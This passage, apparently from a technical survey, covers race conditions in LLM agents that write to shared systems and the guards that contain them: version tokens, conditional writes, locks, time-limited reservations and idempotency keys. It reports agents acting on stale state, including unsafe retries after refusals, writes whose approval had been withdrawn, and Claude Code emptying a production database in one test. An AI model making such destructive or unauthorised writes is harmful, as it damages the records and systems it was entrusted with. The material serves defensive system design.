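In the scripted trials, the second program made its change at the worst possible moment. Zheng and colleagues also ran trials with random timing. In those, the agent waited 0.3 seconds between its read and its write while other programs each made about 20 changes a second to recently created resources.

With one such program and 30% of its changes benign, the version guard falsely blocked 2.8% of 400 attempts, and its safe completion rate was 91.8%, close to the condition guard's 94.5%. With sixteen programs and 70% of changes benign, the version guard falsely blocked 45.5% of attempts, and its safe completion rate fell to 33.5%. The epoch guard is a poor choice for a busy system because it blocks a write after a change to any resource. Even with one program, it falsely blocked 95.2% of attempts.

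The version guard's cost therefore depends on how often the particular record changes and how long the agent takes. If benign changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one during a gap of *g* hours is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda g}$$

Suppose an order gets one benign change an hour on average. An agent that takes three minutes has about a 5% chance of a false block. If the agent has to wait eight hours for a manager's approval, a false block is almost certain.

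### Version numbers supplied by the model

A version guard can get the version from the software that runs the tools, which records it when serving the read, or from the model, which writes it into its proposal. Zheng and colleagues tried both on the 3,456 saved proposals. There were no unsafe writes when the guard used the recorded version, but 4.9% of decisions ended in one when it used the model's version.

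An agent that gives the wrong expected version can still pass the check if the resource happens to reach that version. For example, the agent might read the snapshot at version 17 but give 18 as the expected version, perhaps because it takes "expected" to mean the version after its own write.

1. Another program records the failed validation, and the snapshot moves to version 18.
2. The agent's promotion arrives with the number 18.
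3. The database finds that 18 equals 18 and promotes a snapshot that has failed validation.

If the model had copied 17 correctly, the database would have refused.

Phi-4-mini accounts for the entire 4.9%. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version from the one it had been shown, and 14.7% of its decisions led to an unsafe write. Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B had no unsafe writes in this set. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, had a similar rate to Phi-4-mini, 14.8%, which rose to 31.7% when the researchers collected new proposals from it on different hardware. An average across models therefore does little to predict how a particular model will behave.

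A wrong version number that matches nothing causes a false block instead. Phi-4-mini's safe completion was 35.2% when it supplied the version numbers itself and 38.7% with the recorded ones, so letting the model supply them made the guard worse in both respects. Wrong guesses can easily match by accident when versions are simple counters. If the version token were a long hash, a wrong guess would almost never match and would probably cause a false block.

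The model's confidence is no better at identifying dangerous writes. Each proposal included the model's stated confidence, and 87% of these ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale. A guard that stopped only low-confidence proposals reduced unsafe writes from 39.3% to 39.1%. Prompt warnings about outdated readings and changes by other programs made no difference to two of the models, but Phi-4-mini held back more often, and its unsafe writes fell from 34.6% to 30.1%.

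These results make sense because a change made after the read doesn't appear in the model's context. A more capable model given the same context has the same problem. Zheng and colleagues also tested two larger models. Without a guard, Gemma4-31B made unsafe writes in 41.7% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 38.5%. But all the models ran in compressed form on the researchers' own machines, and the prompts were short templates, so the study doesn't show how a leading commercial model would behave in a long task where it could choose to read again.

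### Missing and faulty clauses

The condition guard works only if its condition is complete and correct. The condition has an operational clause about the resource's status, a policy clause, an integrity clause about damaged or incomplete data, and a duplicate clause that stops the same change from happening twice. Zheng and colleagues removed or corrupted parts of the condition and repeated the scripted trials to measure the effect.

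| Defect in the condition | Invalidating changes that got through | Where they came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | |
| Integrity clause missing | 0% | |
| Duplicate clause missing | 10.0% | A quarter of slow updates and a quarter of timeouts |
| Integrity and duplicate clauses missing | 15.0% | The same, and a quarter of partial writes |
| Operational clause missing | 16.2% | 81.2% of stale readings |
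| Policy clause missing | 20.0% | All changes by another party |
| Policy clause tested against an old copy | 20.0% | All changes by another party |
| Clauses with the wrong scope | 36.2% | 81.2% of stale readings and all changes by another party |

If the guard lacks a clause, it allows exactly the errors that clause would have stopped. Without the policy clause, for example, the guard would promote a snapshot even after someone had withdrawn permission for it. The same error occurs if the guard tests an old copy of the policy, because that copy still shows the permission.

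Removing the integrity clause alone let no unwanted writes through, because the duplicate clause blocked the same cases. When both clauses were missing, partial writes also got through. A developer who deletes every clause that makes no difference in a test may therefore remove the only protection left after a later mistake.

None of these defects caused a false block, so they are hard to notice. In the replays of proposals from Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, safe completion was 76.6% both with the full condition and without the policy clause. An operator who tracked only completed tasks would see no sign that the guard had stopped enforcing the policy. To find the omission, someone would have to check the stored results against the policy or test a forbidden write.

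The study tested only defects that allowed writes that should have been blocked. A condition can also be too strict. For example, the airline rule stopped basic-economy customers from changing cabin, although only flight changes were forbidden. A condition guard with that mistake would block valid writes whether or not anything had changed.

Even the full condition covers only the hazards written into it. Zheng and colleagues tried five others, and all five got past the condition guard.

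A large company may have hundreds of tools, so one option is to have a language model write these lists. *Contract2Tool* (2026) tested how well models could infer a tool's contract, meaning what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. When the models had only the tool's name, they got the whole contract exactly right 43% of the time. For the requirements alone, they averaged 0.77 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and invented items.

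One version of the experiment provided only a name. Others added descriptions, documentation and records of earlier runs. The strongest set of contracts came from Claude Opus 4.8 with both documentation and run records. Even so, inferred conditions need careful review before an agent relies on them to guard a write, because a single omission can let through every case of one kind.

### What agents did after a refusal

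In the retry experiment described earlier, more informative notices cut unsafe retries from 48.2% to 1.6%. Unsafe retries were most common when an earlier change had taken effect but was slow to appear. In those cases, the models retried 81.9% of the time after a version notice with a reading from the outdated copy, which still showed the task as undone. They retried 1.9% of the time when the notice identified the failed clause.

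Notices achieved most of the reduction in retries without naming the clause. Naming it lowered retries by only 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.9) and made no difference for Phi-4-mini or Qwen3-4B. For Llama-3.2-3B, giving the true state alone lowered retries by only 9.8 points, while stating that a precondition had failed lowered them by about 73. This model apparently had to be told that the write was wrong, because it seldom worked that out from the facts.

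Every retry in this experiment was unsafe, so a model that gave up after each refusal would have had a perfect score. After a false block, however, the agent should read the resource again and repeat the write. A good notice should therefore also help the agent recognise when it can continue.

In a test reported in the first version of the paper, a version guard refused 432 writes. After each refusal, the agent got an ordinary new read, which could also be out of date. Agents gave up in 55.8% of cases and tried again in 44.2%. Of these second attempts, 31.9% were unsafe. Zheng and colleagues conclude that detecting a change and handing the decision back to the model is weaker than having software test the condition at every attempt.

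ShiftGuard's main comparison used a fixed set of proposals and stopped after one attempt, so it shows which first attempts each guard blocks but not what agents do after a refusal. Ray points out that once refusals change an agent's later proposals, error rates measured on proposals recorded without a guard may no longer apply. If agents could try again, some of the version guard's false blocks would add only an extra read and a few seconds, while others would leave the customer's task unfinished.

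### Selective revalidation

The condition guard applies the same test to every use of an operation. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by a different team from *CoAgent*'s, proposes a system called ATR that instead records the conditions behind each decision. The paper calls any change to a version a version conflict, and also a decision conflict if the change makes one of the agent's reasons false or impossible to verify.

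In their example, an agent proposes an 80-pound refund and waits for approval. It has five reasons: the order was delivered, the item is defective, nobody has refunded it yet, the amount is within a limit of 100 pounds and the agent has authority to give refunds. Five different changes could occur during the wait:

| Change during the wait | Effect on the agent's reasons | ATR's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
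| The limit falls to 90 | 80 is still within the limit | Keep the refund as proposed |
| The customer's display name changes | None | Refresh the name and keep the refund |
| Staff correct the record to show no defect | The defect reason is false | Return the task to the agent for a new plan |
| The limit falls to 50 | 80 is over the limit | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | The refund has already happened | Block |

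A version guard that covered all these records would refuse the refund after any of the five changes. ATR does the following:

1. When the agent makes its decision, ATR records the facts it relied on, their versions and the conditions that must stay true. Each condition must be one that a program can test. The model's written reasoning doesn't count.
2. Just before the write, ATR reads those facts again and compares their versions.
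3. For each fact that has changed, ATR looks up the decisions that used it and retests only the conditions involved.
4. If several conditions give different results, the strictest response applies. A condition that protects safety or authority also blocks the write if ATR can't test it.
5. If the write may proceed, ATR sends it as a conditional write, with the version tokens from the new readings. If the resource has changed again, the external system refuses and ATR repeats the test.

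The last step seems to break the earlier rule that a token must come from a read the model has received. If the limit has fallen to 90, ATR may send the refund with a token for a version of the policy record that the model never received. This is safe only because ATR has retested the reasons for the refund. The new token ensures that nothing changes after the retest, and the recorded conditions connect the new state to the agent's original decision. If those conditions omit one of the agent's reasons, ATR can approve a write that version binding with the agent's own token would have stopped.

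Lyu, Ren and colleagues tested ATR on refunds, repairs to cloud services and purchasing, with five changes for each. ATR gave the response the developers had specified in all 210,000 runs. A baseline that made the agent start again after any version change also prevented every invalid write, but it discarded all 84,000 decisions that were still good.

This evidence is weaker than the number of runs makes it look, because the program repeated only 15 different cases many times. The developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, and the tests didn't use a language model. The perfect score shows that the program follows its rules, but not that people or models can write the right rules for real work.

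ATR also tested fewer conditions than a version that rechecked everything, averaging 0.6 per change instead of 6.0 in a second set of runs that saved the agent's work to disk and restored it before the write. This saved little time. With 4,093 recorded readings, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and the full check took 2,596, or about 2.6 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time needed to fetch facts from other systems. A small agent could reasonably recheck every condition before each write, which would be simpler and would not rely on ATR correctly recording which facts each decision used.

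Safety depends on that record. Lyu, Ren and colleagues randomly removed the only link between a critical fact and the decision that relied on it. ATR allowed 0.95% of the unsafe writes at a removal rate of 1%, 5.05% at 5%, and 9.97% at 10%, so almost every missing link let an unsafe write through. When the links are uncertain, ATR can connect a decision to everything the agent could see. This prevents errors from missing links but causes more rechecking and perhaps more false blocks. It doesn't help if nobody wrote down the condition.

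### Choosing and combining the checks

A version guard is easier to set up because it needs only a token that changes reliably. It also catches changes that nobody thought to list. For example, if another item replaces the lamp in order 1042, the order would still be pending, but the customer's reason for cancelling may no longer apply.

The condition guard works well for records that change often and operations with a few clear rules, such as stock counts or job queues. It also stops bad writes that a version guard allows because nothing has changed since the read, such as when the agent accepts the customer's story about the driver.

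A write can use both tests:

```
WHERE id = 1042 AND version = 17 AND status = 'pending'
```

This refuses the write if either test fails, so it blocks every write that the version guard would block unnecessarily. That may be acceptable for irreversible writes, where a mistake does more harm than an extra read, and for new tools whose conditions nobody has tested yet.

Another way to reduce false blocks is to list harmless fields instead of the conditions that matter. For order 1042, the shop might declare that delivery notes never affect a cancellation. If the version has changed, the policy layer compares the new record with the one the agent read. If only the delivery note differs and the order is still pending, the policy layer sends the cancellation with the new version token. If anything else differs, it returns the new record to the agent.

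Forgetting to list a condition can let a bad write go through without an error, while forgetting to list a harmless field makes the agent read the order again. The second mistake is less serious, and staff will probably notice it because it causes refusals. But a field that seems harmless for one operation can be important for another. A delivery note that says "leave the parcel with the neighbour at number 12" makes no difference to a cancellation, but an agent about to change the delivery address needs to read it.

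## When the state changes between the check and the write

Even if a guard checks the right facts and they are all true, a bad write can still get through because the facts can change after the check. For example, better rules would not prevent a wrongful cancellation if order 1042 shipped in the two seconds between the policy layer's check and the cancellation.

Checking again only shortens the gap between the check and the write. Suppose the policy layer rereads the order just before it sends the write. The database returns "pending", and the policy layer sends the cancellation. The parcel can ship while either message is crossing the network. A third check would have the same weakness, because some time always passes between the last check and the write. To prevent the race, either the external system has to test the condition as part of making the change, or the warehouse has to hold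 the parcel until the write is finished.

### The chance of a change in the gap

If changes reach a record independently of one another, at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during an interval τ is

$$P(\text{change}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

The same formula gave the chance of a false block during an agent's whole wait, but here τ is only the time between the last check and the write. If a record changes once a minute on average, and the agent spends 30 seconds reasoning between its check and its write, the chance that the record changes in between is about 39%. If the policy layer checks the record a tenth of a second before the write, the chance is about 0.17%. For short gaps the chance is close to λτ, so halving the gap roughly halves the risk, though some risk always remains.

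Small risks add up over many writes. An order that changes once an hour has only a 0.003% chance of changing in the tenth of a second between the check and the write. At a shop whose agents make 10,000 writes a day, that would still happen about twice a week. The harm depends on how many of those changes invalidate the write.

The formula also assumes that changes occur independently of when the agent acts, which is often false. A customer may ask to cancel because they have just learned by email that the warehouse is packing the order. Two agents that respond to the same alarm will act within seconds of each other. An attacker can time a change to fall between the check and the write. In all these cases, the true risk is higher than the formula gives.

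Zheng and colleagues tested a separate check that reads the row, tests the full safety condition in the application and then sends an ordinary write. When they forced another program's change between the check and the write, 45.5% of 3,520 trials ended in an unsafe write. These included all 1,600 trials with an invalidating change, so the check did no better than having no guard. When the changes arrived at random times, the same check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of the 400 attempts at each load, probably a single write. Without a guard, 66.0% of writes were unsafe at one of the heaviest loads.

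A separate check is therefore worth having where nothing better exists, since it removes the risk that builds up while the model thinks. But the 0.2% figure depends on a very short gap between the check and the write. The test database ran locally, and the guard's statements took a median of 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds. A policy layer that calls a remote service may take several hundred times as long, and the risk grows almost in proportion to the delay.

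### Conditional writes, locks and serializable transactions

If the facts and the write are in the same database, there are several ways to remove the gap. One is the conditional write from the earlier examples, with `AND status = 'pending'` in the update.

A row lock makes other programs wait instead:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 1042 FOR UPDATE;
-- the application stops here unless the status is 'pending'
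UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 1042;
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the row. If the warehouse tries to mark the order as shipped, its update waits until the agent's transaction commits or rolls back.

A serializable transaction contains the same steps without the lock. The database tracks what each transaction reads and writes, and guarantees a result that the transactions could have produced by running one at a time. If letting them all finish would break that guarantee, the database cancels one with an error, and the application has to rerun that transaction from its first read.

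| | Conditional write | Row lock | Serializable transaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time in the forced trials | 0.19 ms | 0.52 ms | 0.68 ms |
| Effect of a conflict | The update matches no row | The other program waits | The database cancels a transaction |
| What the application must handle | Zero rows changed | Long waits and deadlocks | Repeated attempts |
| What can still go wrong | A fact outside the row changes | A fact in an unlocked row changes | A program outside the scheme makes a conflicting change |

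The last entry refers to programs that use a weaker kind of transaction. PostgreSQL's full guarantee applies only among serializable transactions.

The conditional write, the lock and the serializable transaction produced no unsafe writes in the forced trials, which used the sixteen operations with their declared conditions, or in the trials with random timing. The serializable transactions had to restart in every forced trial that changed the row. With sixteen other programs and mostly benign changes, the median times were closer together, at 0.28 milliseconds for the conditional write, 0.42 for the lock and 0.46 for the serializable transaction. The difference would be too small to matter to an agent, so a designer can choose the method whose failures are easiest to handle.

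The row lock had the highest safe completion rate in the forced trials, 89.8% compared with 74.4% for the other two. The lock often made the invalidating change wait, so the agent wrote while its condition still held and the change followed a moment later. A system that uses locks might promote a snapshot and immediately afterwards record that the snapshot failed validation. That order breaks no rule, but somebody still has to deal with the promoted snapshot.

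These transactions were short because they began after the agent's simulated thinking time. Peng and Wu (2026) measured the effect of a longer lock in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, a preprint about policies that depend on shared budgets and stock. One transfer held a lock on the whole system while it waited a second for approval, and none of 16 unrelated transfers could finish until the approval arrived. The transaction should therefore start after the model has decided, and it has to read the facts again. Putting only the write inside a transaction doesn't help, because the database then has no record of which facts the decision relied on.

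Throughput also depends on how much each lock covers. In another of Peng and Wu's tests, each operation did 10 milliseconds of work while it held its lock. The system completed 52.7 operations a second with a single lock for everything and 86.4 with a separate lock for each budget. Without that work, the single lock was slightly faster.

### Deleting an artifact that gains a reference

A conditional write can fail when its condition concerns another table. One of the hazards that got past Zheng and colleagues' condition guard was the deletion of a stored file, or artifact, just after another program had added a reference to it. The obvious repair is to search the table of references inside the same update:

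```
UPDATE artifacts SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 7 AND NOT deleted
AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refs WHERE artifact_id = 7);
```

This is a single statement, so it looks as safe as any other conditional write. It does stop the deletion if the reference was already there when the statement began. But under PostgreSQL's "read committed" setting, a statement searches a snapshot of the data that other transactions had committed when it started. Suppose the two programs overlap:

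| Step | Program adding a reference | Program deleting the artifact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Locks the artifact's row and adds a reference, but has not yet committed | |
| 2 | | Starts its update, with a snapshot that contains no references |
| 3 | | Waits for the lock on the artifact's row |
| 4 | Commits and releases the lock | |
| 5 | | Gets the row, relies on the old snapshot and marks the artifact as deleted |

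The deletion waits for the program whose change it must account for, but waiting doesn't refresh its snapshot, so it leaves a reference to a deleted artifact.

The repair that worked takes the lock in one statement and looks for references in the next:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT id FROM artifacts WHERE id = 7 FOR UPDATE;
UPDATE artifacts SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 7 AND NOT deleted
AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refs WHERE artifact_id = 7);
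COMMIT;
```

The deletion now waits in the `SELECT`. By the time the `UPDATE` starts, the other program has committed, so the `UPDATE`'s snapshot includes the reference and the deletion stops. If the deletion gets the lock first, the other program waits, finds the artifact gone and adds no reference.

Zheng and colleagues ran 100 trials of each version under each timing. All three versions deleted the artifact every time when it had no references. The share of unsafe deletions in the other trials was:

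| What the deletion tests | Reference committed earlier | Reference committed during the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The artifact's row | 100% | 100% |
| The row and the references | 0% | 100% |
| The same, after taking the lock | 0% | 0% |

The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds to a median of 2.1. The larger drawback is that every program that adds references has to take the same lock. A maintenance script that inserts a reference without taking it would bring the race back, and neither program would report an error.

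The earlier fix for shipments in a separate table would also work here: raise the version with every related change, and make the deletion conditional on the version. After waiting for a row that another program has changed, PostgreSQL tests the conditions on that row again, so it would find the new version. Serializable transactions, which the comparison didn't include, should also catch the conflict if both programs use them, because whichever program ran first would make the other fail.

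### Permission held by another service

A database can't lock a fact stored in another service. Companies often keep approvals and access rights in a separate system, so the policy layer has to check that system before writing to the database. Zheng and colleagues simulated this with an authorization check outside the transaction, followed by a conditional write that tested everything except the permission. When they forced changes between the check and the write, 320 of 3,520 trials (9.1%) ended in an unsafe write. These were all the trials in which somebody withdrew permission. When the timing was random, the rate was at most 0.5%.

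A version check on the resource being written doesn't detect that an approval has lapsed or been withdrawn. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a preprint on approvals that lapse before an agent acts, gives the example of a software deployment whose only approval has just been withdrawn. The software, the target and the specification are unchanged, so a resource check passes and the deployment goes ahead.

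Santos-Grueiro tested the same situation with a ticket service and a separate approval service. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout.

| Guard | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If-Match on the ticket | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| A new read of both services | Write stopped | Write goes through |
| Single-use reservation | Write stopped | Write stopped |

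Each entry had the same outcome in all 15 runs. The repeated runs add little evidence, because the model's request was already set before the approval changed, and after that only the guard affected the outcome.

The reservation works by moving the permission to the service that makes the write:

1. The approval service confirms that the approval is still valid and issues a reservation. It names the exact change, the ticket's version and an expiry time, and it contains a number that the agent can use only once.
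2. The ticket service checks the reservation and marks it as used in the same transaction as the write.
3. Any later attempt with the same number fails.

Withdrawing the approval after the first step doesn't cancel the reservation, so this design limits the race without removing it. If the reservation lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, then

$$\text{time of write} - \text{time of issue} \le \tau + 2\epsilon$$

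Santos-Grueiro proved for a formal model that a 300-millisecond reservation can outlive the approval by at most 302 milliseconds when clocks are accurate to one millisecond. The tests between services didn't measure withdrawals of approval during the reservation's lifetime, because every withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation. An organisation that needs a withdrawal to take effect immediately must be able to cancel reservations or coordinate the two services at the moment of the write.

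A shorter reservation limits how long an outdated permission can be used, but it may expire before a valid write arrives. With sixteen workers changing different tickets, about 96% of attempts finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. When the same workers shared one slow client program, the median delay was 342 milliseconds and almost no attempts finished within 100. When they all tried to change the same ticket, at most one in sixteen succeeded, because the first write changed the version and invalidated the other reservations. Longer reservations didn't prevent this.

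### Shared budgets and slow approvals

Whether a write is allowed sometimes depends on a figure that other writes change. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each want to transfer one credit from different accounts. Both agents check the limit before either transfer goes through, so each finds that 9 plus 1 is allowed, and the team ends up spending 11. Binding each write to its own account's version would not catch this, since neither agent touches the other's account.

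In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A policy engine that received the current total with each request let through 80.8 on average, while Peng and Wu's own system, MasuGate, let through exactly 50. In MasuGate, each tool, and each fact that a policy can read, has a declared list of the shared figures it involves. The system locks those figures while it evaluates the policy and makes the change. An ordinary transaction hand-written for this one rule also let through exactly 50, so MasuGate's advantage is that people can edit the rules without rewriting the transaction.

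Approval by a person stretches the gap from milliseconds to hours. Peng and Wu compared several ways to treat the budget while an approval is pending, in tests where another transfer wanted the same money:

- Checking the budget again after the approval prevented overspending, but the competing transfer always took the money first, so every approved transfer failed.
- Holding the budget until the decision kept every approval usable. The competing transfer had to wait about a second for the answer and then failed.
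- Reserving only the amount in question also kept every approval usable, and the competing transfer failed immediately.

Reserving looks best for money and stock, which a system can set aside in portions, but it slows unrelated transfers somewhat. In a crowded test with 64 teams, 12.4% of these transfers finished during the one-second wait with reservations, compared with 18.0% with a later recheck and 7.5% with holds. All of the tests ran from scripts without a language model, so they don't measure how often real agents compete for the same budget.

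Many agent frameworks don't recheck anything after an approval. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. In 23 runs with five models, Santos-Grueiro changed the permission or the record before the program resumed. LangChain carried out all 28 writes that were no longer authorized. None of them went through when one check was added before the tool ran and another inside the ticket service's transaction. The model doesn't run between the approval and the write, so telling it to reread the record would not have prevented any of these writes.

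The agent can also change the state itself between the check and the write. In another case, all five models put two writes to the same ticket into one reply, and both were approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first write raised the version, so the approval no longer covered the second, but unmodified LangChain made both writes.

Warnings help when the model still has time to read them. In a separate set of tasks, Santos-Grueiro changed an approval or another required fact partway through and counted how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorized change. Without a warning, the counts were 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 26 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With a warning, they fell to 1, 0 and 15. In 12 of those 15 Qwen runs, the model had requested the write and its preparation together, before any warning could reach it.

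### Services without a conditional write

Some services offer neither a conditional write nor a lock. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers by topic and found only two about races between a check and a write.

The earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), started from the tasks in AgentDojo, where agents work with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. Removing tasks that test prompt injection and tasks that need only one call left 66. Lilienthal and Hong labelled 56 of these by hand as vulnerable, meaning that one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed.

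They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o as the agent:

- A language model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watched for pairs of calls that GPT-4o had labelled as risky from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
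- A "fused" tool ran both calls of a risky pair as one operation. In the Slack tasks, the average time between the calls fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This counts runs with a risky sequence of calls, not successful attacks or records that ended up wrong, and nobody tested what happened if the data changed between the check and the write. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the fall is from about eight runs to five. The starting figure is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans. The 12% may cover only the sequences that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight.

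Fusing the tools gives the most useful of these results, because it removes the time the model spends reading one output and requesting the next call. Across the combined test, the gap shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. For a record that changes once a minute, the chance of a change in the gap would fall from 2.9% to 0.13%. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused operation atomic, but a function that sends a read and then an ordinary write still leaves a gap between them. Fusing also works only where a program can make the decision. If the model has to judge what the first call returned, the calls must stay separate.

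### Web pages and screens

Browser agents have the same problem with web pages. The agent takes a screenshot or reads the page's structure, the model processes it for several seconds, and the click lands on whatever the page shows by then. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the later study that Rashidi found, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. All ten failed on at least one of three kinds of change.

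The first kind of change moves or covers elements on the page. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement loaded late and covered part of the area an agent meant to click, so the click opened the advertiser's page. Agents that click at screen coordinates were vulnerable to this, but naming the target element often prevented it, because the browser then finds the element wherever it has moved or reports that it is gone.

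Naming the element doesn't help when the effect of using it changes. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price refreshes to $700 while the model is generating its response. The "buy" button still works and hasn't moved, so clicking it would buy the ticket at $700. Jiang and colleagues also tested steps that expire, such as entering a one-time password. If the model takes longer to respond than the password stays valid, the agent can get stuck requesting new passwords and failing each time.

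A browser has no operation that tests the page and clicks in one step, and the agent can't freeze the page while the model thinks. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a program that records changes to the page's structure, text and layout from the moment the agent looks at it. Just before the click, the program checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. This reduces the gap between the check and the click from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds.

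If a page changes once a minute, the chance that it changes within a tenth of a second is the 0.17% calculated earlier. A page that is still loading might change five times a second, which raises the chance to 39%. Like the epoch guard, the check can also cancel a harmless click because an advertisement rotated elsewhere on the page. The check covers only the page, so it can't detect that the last ticket has sold if the page still shows one available.

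The website's own server can enforce a price condition more reliably, if it lets the agent state one. For example, a broker's limit order buys a share only at or below a given price, and an auction site may accept a maximum bid. Both are conditional writes. An agent should use such an option when it is available instead of reading the price and pressing "buy". When it isn't, a person probably needs to check the final total of any purchase that matters.

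### When a timeout hides the outcome

An agent may also not learn whether a write succeeded. If the connection drops after it sends a refund request, the agent can't tell whether the shop's system issued the refund. The customer may get the money twice if the agent tries again, or nothing if it gives up.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests checking the external system before retrying a write. After an unclear result, software around the tool waits briefly and checks whether the intended change is there. The software reports success if the change is there, resends the request if it is clearly missing, and doesn't resend if the check returns "unknown". The check has to cover the whole change, because a write can succeed only in part and leave, for example, an invoice row with no amount.

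The experiment used two simulated office tasks and a small Gemini model, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the simulated system had received them. An agent that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. With the check, both figures fell to 20%. The comparison favors the check, because the unprotected agent's prompt told it to retry without checking.

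In a separate, smaller comparison, checking without retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying. Without retries, about 80% of runs succeeded and 20% produced duplicates, compared with 72% and 28% with retries. The difference may be due to chance, but each retry gives the system another opportunity to fail.

Checking before a retry is also subject to a race condition. The agent's first refund request might be delayed in the network instead of lost. The software finds no refund and sends the request again, and then both requests arrive. Because the check and the write are separate steps, the state can change between them.

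### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key closes that gap if the external system supports it. The key is a unique label for one intended operation, and the software sends the same key with every attempt. The system stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result and changes nothing. In the earlier example, an idempotency key would have prevented the second 30-euro refund, which the customer got because their balance had returned to its old value.

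An idempotency key must stay the same across retries of one operation and differ between operations. In the Gemini experiment, the software computed it from the agent, the action, its contents and a rounded timestamp. A retry in the next time period would get a new key, so the operation could run twice. Two separate refunds of the same amount to one customer within a period would share a key, and the customer would not receive the second. It is safer to create a random key when the model first proposes the write and to store it until the outcome is known.

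The policy layer should hold the key, as it holds the version token, because a model may not reuse it reliably. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key for a retry along with an extra key they didn't need. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the extra one as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt described it as an "Alternative key string". Two other versions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, made no mistakes with either description.

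Even a perfect idempotency key only prevents one operation from being repeated, so it doesn't make a late first attempt safe. Suppose the agent's first request to cancel order 1042 never arrives, the parcel ships, and the agent retries with the same key. The shop has no record of the key, so it carries out the cancellation. The retry therefore still needs its condition, such as `status = 'pending'`. A key also doesn't stop two agents from refunding the same purchase, because each agent uses its own key.

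When a request carries both a key and a version, the server should look up the key first. A successful write raises the version, so a server that checks the version first will reject a retry of that write and make a completed refund look like a failed one.

An unknown outcome also leaves any reserved money in doubt. Peng and Wu outline a procedure for outside services that can't join a database transaction. The system reserves the budget, records what it is about to do, calls the service with a key, and then uses or releases the reservation depending on the result. If nobody can establish the result, the budget stays reserved. This seems sound, but they leave its design and testing to future work.

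### Compensating actions

When nothing can prevent a bad write, a later write may reverse it. Database engineers call this a compensating action. For example, if a shop cancels an order that has already shipped, it can set the order's status back to "shipped" and reverse the refund.

Compensation is better at correcting records than at undoing the consequences of an error. By the time anyone notices, the customer may have read the cancellation message and bought another lamp, and the stock system may have counted the first lamp as returned and sold it to someone else. Each program that acted on the wrong status needs its own correction, and the shop may be unable to reverse some effects, such as a payment the recipient has already withdrawn.

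The compensating action is also a write, so the state may have changed before it too. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 30 euros to a store credit of 50, and the customer then spends 20 of the resulting 80. Restoring the old balance of 50 would reverse the charge for the purchase and leave the customer with 20 euros too much. Subtracting 30 from the current 60 gives the correct 30. The subtraction could also time out, so it needs an idempotency key. If the original refund may never have happened, the shop has to check that first, or the correction could take money from a customer who received none.

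A system can make compensation more useful by postponing the irreversible step. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, deletion only marks the artifact as deleted. The system could wait a day, then take the lock and search for references again before erasing the data. Staff would then have a day to restore an artifact that something still needs.

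## Writes that depend on several readings

Version binding and conditional writes protect the resource that an agent changes. But an agent often reads a value from one resource and writes it to another. If the source changes after the read, the value can be out of date even though the target hasn't changed, and a check of the target alone will still allow the write.

### Values copied from another file

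Rapoport's test of Claude Code measured how often this happens. His employer, Backslash Security, published it in August 2026. The company sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding such failures.

Besides the login setting and the reset script described earlier, the test covered a secret key and a database host. In each case, a configuration file changed after the agent read it. Rapoport scored the files and data the models left behind and ignored the models' own reports.

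| Change after the read | Error | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login requirement switched on | Wrote production settings with it off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Secret key replaced after a leak | Put the old key into a script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Database moved to a new host | Wrote the old host into the connection code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Branch switch pointed a reset script at production | Emptied the production database | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

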